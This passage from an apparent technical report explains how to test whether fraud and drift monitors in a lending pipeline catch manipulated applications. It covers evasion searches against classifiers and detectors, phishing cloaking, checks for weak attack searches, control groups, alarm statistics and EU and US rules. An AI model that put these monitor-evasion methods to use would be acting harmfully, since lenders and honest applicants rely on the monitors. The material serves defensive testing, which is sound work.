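A detection test may seem pointless if adaptive adversaries keep evading monitors. A lender that expects to be evaded could skip it and go straight to the evasion test, or give up on monitors.

The 2017 results are one reason to keep detection tests. Six of the ten detectors performed poorly against an attacker who made no effort to avoid them, and a detection test with a good attack was enough to show this. Such a test is also much easier to repeat, because the tester can run the same inputs after every software update.

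Real attackers may not adapt much either. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers mostly use simple tactics and find weaknesses by guessing. The 100 phishing pages that NIST counts as adversarial examples come from this paper, but the paper presents the case as showing a lack of evidence of adversarial examples. The two probably disagree about whether the term covers tricks that people think up without an algorithm, such as blurring an image. A detection test can include such tricks whether or not the term covers them.

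Attackers also often lack information that researchers assume they have. Apruzzese and colleagues describe "invisible" systems, whose users may learn only after a long delay, or never, whether the software reacted to them. A loan applicant usually learns the decision but not the score, and may never hear that a monitor raised an alarm. Research has concentrated on other kinds of system. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% focused on computer vision and 89% tested only neural networks, although many lenders use decision trees.

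Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious features in common, not computing an adversarial example. This is encouraging for monitors that look at groups of cases, since attackers without such a tool are likely to submit applications that resemble one another.

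However, the evidence about real attackers comes mostly from attacks that someone noticed. The phishing figures, for example, came from pages the detector was already uncertain about. Known attacks are therefore probably less sophisticated, on average, than attacks overall.

A detection test can show whether an alarm works at all, even if it reveals nothing about an adversary's skill. Antivirus software has a standard test for this, the EICAR file, a short, harmless text file that antivirus makers have agreed their programs will report as a virus. If a user saves the file on a computer and no warning appears, the scanner may be switched off or set up incorrectly. A warning shows that the scanner is running, but not whether it would catch a new virus.

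Boundary-probing inputs can serve the same purpose in a lending pipeline. A monitor might stop working because a software update renamed a feature, or because alerts go to the inbox of someone who has left the company. Sending a few known inputs through the pipeline every week would reveal either problem without involving an adversary. These inputs can also test slightly more than the EICAR file does, as long as the monitor has no list of them. If developers keep adjusting the monitor until it catches the same inputs, it may end up recognising only those, and the test will then show only that inputs reach the monitor and its alerts reach someone.

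### Attackers who adapt

Researchers who expect attackers to adapt can accept all of this and still object that past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Attackers use simple tactics while those tactics work, and a better monitor gives them a reason to change.

Suppose a dishonest broker submits 50 false applications and earns $5,000 from each one that gets through. Simple forgeries succeed 20 times and bring in $100,000. Studying the lender's monitors would cost $120,000 and raise the number of successes to 40, for a profit of $80,000, so the broker is better off with simple forgeries. If the lender then improves its monitors so that only two simple forgeries succeed, they bring in $10,000, and studying the monitors becomes the better choice. The lender's records from before the improvement would contain no sign of an adaptive attacker.

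The improvement is still worthwhile, because the broker's profit falls from $100,000 to $80,000 and some brokers won't have $120,000 to invest. But the lender cannot assume that future attacks will look like the ones it has seen.

Recent work supports parts of this reply. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that very few real attackers have used gradient-based methods against a system in service, but they found that adversarial examples were a practical way to evade Gmail's malware detection. Google has since deployed a defence that they helped develop. They do not claim that it solves the problem. They aimed to increase the effort an attack requires until the machine-learning component was no longer the easiest part of the system to attack, which is close to Apruzzese and colleagues' economic view.

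Attackers can also adapt without using gradients. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues) examines phishing messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every security layer. The researchers say that sophisticated evasion techniques are becoming more common, including cloaking, which hides a page's real content from automated scanners. The sample has the opposite gap to the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues, because it contains only messages that got past the software and that a person then recognised. It cannot be used to estimate the share of attacks that succeed, but it shows that some attackers design their messages to evade the defences.

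How much an attacker should know in an evasion test is a matter of judgement. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifiers they tested, which detect intrusions in network traffic. They consider this highly unrealistic for an internal system that outsiders cannot query, but reasoned that a defence that holds under these conditions should do even better in practice.

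That reasoning works only if the defence passes. If it fails against an attacker with unrealistic knowledge, a real attacker might still be unable to get past it. An evasion test is therefore most informative when the monitor withstands a thorough search by an attacker with generous limits, or when it fails against an attacker with realistic ones.

For a lender, those limits depend on who the adversary is. A single applicant may get one or two attempts a year and see only the final decision. A broker with 200 applications a week can compare many approvals and rejections, and may work out roughly where the threshold lies. An employee may see provisional scores and the edges of the review band. An evasion test that assumes full knowledge of the band would be realistic for the employee but would overstate what the applicant knows.

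## Designing the test and reading its result

Before running any test cases, the tester has to decide what manipulation the monitors should catch and then check that the test inputs contain it. Whether the detection rate can be trusted depends mostly on this preparation.

### The procedure

The tester first writes down the manipulation and its limits. For a lender, the tester might write "applicants overstate their income by up to 20% and change nothing else", and add who would do it and how often they could apply. The starting cases should be clear rejections, so that any approval is wrong.

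Next, the tester builds the inputs with one of the search methods described earlier. These methods work on features, so the tester converts each finished input back into a completed form, as an applicant would submit it.

The tester then runs every form through the current version of the pipeline to confirm that the decision flips. Some will fail, perhaps because the form rounds income or because the lender has retrained the model since the search. Suppose the tester builds 200 inputs, of which 150 flip the decision, and the monitor raises an alarm on 90 of those 150. The detection rate is then 60%. Dividing by all 200 would give 45%, because it counts as misses 50 inputs that never led to a wrong approval. The error can be much larger. If a careless search flipped only 50 of the 200 decisions and the monitor caught all 50, the wrong calculation would give 25% instead of 100%.

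The tester also fixes the alert levels before injecting anything, because anyone who has seen the results can usually find a level that makes them look good. The tester needs separate ordinary weeks for setting a level and for measuring its false-alarm rate. Weekly monitors produce so few results that this rate stays uncertain for a long time. If a lender sets the level on 26 ordinary weeks and gets no false alarms in the next 26, the true rate could still be about 11% a week, or nearly six false alarms a year.

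The tester then injects the confirmed inputs at several doses and distances past the boundary. The table gives the chance of an alarm from each of two counts described earlier, when the baseline is known and the alert level is set at three standard deviations.

| Altered applications in the week | Count just above the threshold, just-across inputs | Count of the whole review band, well-across inputs |
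|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3% | 2% |
| 50 | 24% | 9% |
| 100 | 94% | 63% |
| 150 | over 99% | 98% |

Testing only at 100 just-across inputs a week would make the first count look excellent, even though it would usually miss 50 a week. A more useful result to report is the weekly number at which the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of weeks, which is about 94 applications for the first count and 129 for the second.

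For a drift monitor, each week is a single trial, however many altered applications that week contains. A tester who injects 100 altered applications into one week and gets an alarm has one success in one trial. To estimate the detection rate, the tester has to repeat the injection in many different weeks.

Finally, the tester records every alarm and what people did about it. Of the 90 alarms in the example, staff might open 70 and stop 40 loans before the money goes out. The monitor detected 60% of the manipulated applications, but the lender would have kept only 27% of the wrong approvals from becoming loans. The time of each alarm also matters, because a weekly drift alarm on Monday is too late for a loan paid out the previous Thursday.

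### Checking that the test could have found a failure

A good result means little if a bad monitor would have got the same one. A simple check for a detection test is to switch the monitor off in a copy of the pipeline and run the test again. The detection rate should drop to zero. If it doesn't, the tester is counting alarms from something other than the monitor.

An evasion test needs a different check, because a search that finds no way past a monitor may be a poor search. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant a weakness that a competent search must find. They replace only the classifier's last layer, and train the new layer to give the original image one label and some altered images at the edge of the allowed range a different label. This ensures that every image they use has a successful attack. They then run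 the original search on the modified classifier and count how often it succeeds.

The check flagged the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences. One search found the planted weakness for only 4% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to code that let some of the network's internal averages change during the attack. They fixed the code and raised the number of search steps from 20 to 75, after which the search found every planted weakness. The real defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to at most 1%.

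For a classifier with a detector, the check has two versions. In the first, the planted examples do not set off the detector. A search that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because the detector may rarely fire in the modified task. In the second version, the search therefore has to flip the label and set off the detector. One published evaluation scored 26% on the first version and 63% on the second because its search ignored the detector. A search that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy under attack from 99% to below 12%.

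A lender can do something similar by changing its review band. In the two-feature credit model, the applicant with a score of 0.44 has to move 0.13 units to get past the band, so a search limited to 0.10 units is correct if it finds no evasion. To learn whether the search would find an evasion if one existed, the tester can run it on a copy of the pipeline in which the band ends at 0.55. An evasion then exists 0.09 units away, so a search that still finds nothing is too weak.

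The planted weakness also has to be hard enough to find by chance. A hundred random changes, spread evenly over the permitted area, would find this one about 84% of the time. If the band ended at 0.56 instead, they would find it only about 13% of the time, so finding it with the search would be much better evidence that the search works. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version, making it easier until the search nearly always succeeds, and then comparing the search with random changes.

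Two flawed evaluations passed the check. In one, random changes alone succeeded on more than 75% of images. In the other, the researchers had set the attack to change whatever label the classifier gave, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The check could not reveal this flaw because the modified classifier makes no mistakes on its planted data. Confirming that every label change produced a wrong decision would have revealed it.

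*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six signs of problems in the search itself, which apply to searches that use gradients.

| Warning sign | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Part of the system has no usable slope | Replace that part with a smooth approximation during the search |
| Tiny changes to the input change the loss by 10% or more | The system is random or its output is very uneven | Average over many slightly different inputs |
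| The search finds a successful input but returns a failed one | The code keeps only the last input | Keep the best input found |
| The loss is still falling noticeably in the last ten steps | The search stopped too early | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The input fools a simplified copy but not the full system | The search ignored a component, such as a detector | Include every component in the search |
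| The search fails even with no limit on the change | The search is stuck | Change the quantity it tries to minimise |

The four most widely used Python libraries for making adversarial examples all had the third fault. The last sign is especially clear in lending, because a search with no limits could turn a rejected application into a copy of an approved one. If such a search fails, there is always something wrong with it.

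Pintor and colleagues re-examined seven defences with known flaws in their original evaluations, using 100 test images for each. Under the original attacks, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 32% to 95%. After the researchers addressed the warning signs, it was 9% or lower for all seven. They also ran standard automated attacks on six well-regarded models. On each model, the last sign appeared for at least two of the ten images they checked. This casts doubt on the tests of those models but doesn't show that the models are weak. A search with none of the six signs can also miss a better attack.

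### The control group

A monitor that raises an alarm on 60% of the boundary-probing inputs may be responding to the size of the changes, or to something odd about synthetic records in general. To find out, the tester needs a control group of synthetic records with equally large changes that don't flip the decision.

In the two-feature model, the applicant at 0.44 reaches the threshold by adding 0.03 to income and 0.04 to credit history. A matching control adds 0.04 to income and subtracts 0.03 from credit history. Both changes have length 0.05, but the second leaves the score at 0.44 because it runs parallel to the boundary. The tester should build both inputs with the same software and submit them in the same way.

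If the monitor raises 90 alarms on 150 boundary-probing inputs and 84 on 150 controls, the rates are 60% and 56%. If the groups are independent, the difference of four percentage points has a standard error of nearly six, so the test provides no evidence that the monitor responds to the crossing. If the monitor raised only 15 alarms on the controls, the difference would be 50 points, far more than chance could explain.

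A monitor that reacts to large changes may still be useful against people who misstate their figures by a lot, but it would raise just as many alarms about harmless changes of the same size. A monitor that reacts to signs of the test software is worse, because real applicants don't use that software. To tell the two apart, the tester can add a second control group of unaltered applications, rebuilt and submitted through the test software, since alarms on those cannot come from the size of a change.

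A monitor can work as intended and still raise alarms at the same rate in both groups. The lender's review band is meant to flag scores near the threshold, so it would flag both the applicant who moves to 0.50 and the control who stays at 0.44. Because controls also trigger it, an alarm from the band is not evidence of manipulation, and the reviewer has to find that evidence.

A third group should contain applications that crossed the threshold honestly, for instance because the applicant repaid a debt. The alarm rate in this group indicates what share of honest applicants would face extra checks.

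### Small samples and rare manipulation

Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 46 of 50 confirmed inputs, a detection rate of 92%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(p + k²/2n ± k · √(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)) / (1 + k²/n).

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of inputs, and k is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.92 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 81% to 97%. At the lower end, the detector would miss nearly one manipulated application in five.

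A detector that misses none of 60 inputs could still have a true miss rate near 5%. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of no misses in 60 inputs is (1 − m)⁶⁰, which equals 0.05 when m = 4.9%. To rule out a miss rate of 1% by the same standard, a lender needs 299 detections without a miss.

Both calculations assume independent inputs. If the tester made all 60 by editing six original applications ten times each, the results within each set of ten would probably be similar. In the worst case, the 60 inputs count as six independent results, and six detections without a miss are consistent with a miss rate as high as 39%.

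The calculations also assume that the tester chose the number of inputs in advance. A tester who keeps adding inputs until the result looks good will tend to overstate the detection rate. Solozobov points to confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops. They suit a lender that injects a few cases every week and wants to check the running total.

A monitor with a high detection rate can also raise mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applications are manipulated, and the monitor detects 90% of them but also flags 1% of ordinary applications. It raises 18 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms are true. In a test set with equal numbers of manipulated and ordinary applications, about 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. The tester therefore has to recalculate the share of true alarms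 using the rate of manipulation the lender expects.

Catching all 20 manipulated applications would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 64%. But testers often measure the false-alarm rate on too few cases. If the 1% came from three alarms on 300 ordinary applications, its 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%, and the share of alarms that are true could be from 6% to 35%.

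### Replay, parallel copies and live injection

The safest way to run the test is to replay old applications with the test inputs mixed in, because no applicant is affected. The tester can repeat the experiment on hundreds of combinations of weeks and doses, and the lender already knows who repaid the approved loans that have ended. But a replay cannot reveal that an alert goes to an abandoned inbox, and the old applications may contain manipulation that nobody noticed.

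A parallel copy receives the same applications as the live pipeline, plus the test inputs, but nobody acts on its decisions. Solozobov describes this arrangement as standard practice at large payment processors, which use it to try out new models before adopting them. The arrangement tests the monitors with current data and connections. The tester should first send ordinary applications through both systems and compare the scores, because a copy with an outdated setting would not match the live pipeline. The copy reveals little about reviewers, who will probably behave differently if they know their decisions don't count.

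Live injection sends the test inputs through the real pipeline. It is the only one of the three methods that tests the software, the alerts and the staff together under normal conditions, but it can harm real applicants. If reviewers spend 12 minutes on each application, 100 test inputs take them 20 hours, and other people wait longer for an answer. The monitors' automatic responses are a greater danger. Suppose the test sets off an alarm that raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.52. If scores are spread evenly within the range just above the threshold, about 100 ordinary applicants a week would lose an approval.

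The lender should therefore switch off such automatic responses during the test, or have a person approve them. It also needs a block on payment that doesn't depend on a reviewer catching the test input. The names and account numbers should not belong to real people, because a credit check could be recorded on someone's file. One person should have the authority to stop the test at any time.

Reviewers should know that the lender runs such tests, but not which applications are tests. Airport screeners likewise know that some of the threats they see are projected images. Someone outside the review team keeps the list of test applications. Afterwards, the tester can show each reviewer 50 test inputs and 50 ordinary applications and ask which are which. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers, with a standard deviation of five, so a reviewer who got 65 right had probably learned to recognise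 the tests.

Before the lender retrains the model, it has to remove the test inputs from the training data. At 100 a week, they would add up to 5,200 in a year. None of these invented borrowers would ever default, so if the data is exported carelessly, they might all be recorded as loans without problems. The new model would then learn that applications with overstated incomes are safe. The lender also has to remove the inputs from the drift monitors' reference data and from its approval statistics.

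Each test input needs an identifier that stays with it through every system but is hidden from the models and the reviewers. The lender can then search the final training data for the identifiers and confirm that none remain. It should archive the inputs separately, along with the model version and alert levels, so that it can repeat the test.

A sensible order is to first use replay to find the doses and distances at which the monitors fail, then use a parallel copy to check the current setup, and finally use a small number of live inputs to test the parts that involve people.

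### What rules and standards require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence that a lender can detect manipulation. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. The Act also requires developers to keep dated and signed test reports. But Article 15 sets no minimum detection rate and does not prescribe a test with manipulated inputs.

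Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, and override its decisions, and they must be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. A test with boundary-probing inputs could help show that this oversight works, although the article does not specifically require evidence that reviewers recognise manipulated cases.

Neither article applies to lenders yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain both articles. The National Law Review reports that the date for credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028.

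NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning provides common terms for attacks and defences, and classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. A tester can use these categories to describe the manipulation in the first step of the procedure. The taxonomy is voluntary and doesn't require anyone to run a test or prove that a monitor works.

US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers testing before use, comparison of predictions with real outcomes, and continued monitoring, and it recommends critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective. It does not mention manipulated inputs, so a bank could follow all of it, testing its credit model on new applicants and later periods, without learning whether a false income figure would trigger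 an alert.

The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the regulator of national banks, accompanied the guidance and withdrew a separate 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models.

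Examiners may ask for more than the guidance specifies. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026), based on unnamed sources, describes examiners asking banks how they use AI in lending and what human oversight they have. The sources said the regulators were gathering information and not yet prescribing particular measures.

The April guidance excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that reads applicants' letters. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the OCC addressed such systems in a framework for its examiners dated 4 November 2026. The framework includes testing whether controls work and keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct important AI actions. It adds no new requirements for banks, so it doesn't require them to show that they can detect a manipulated letter.
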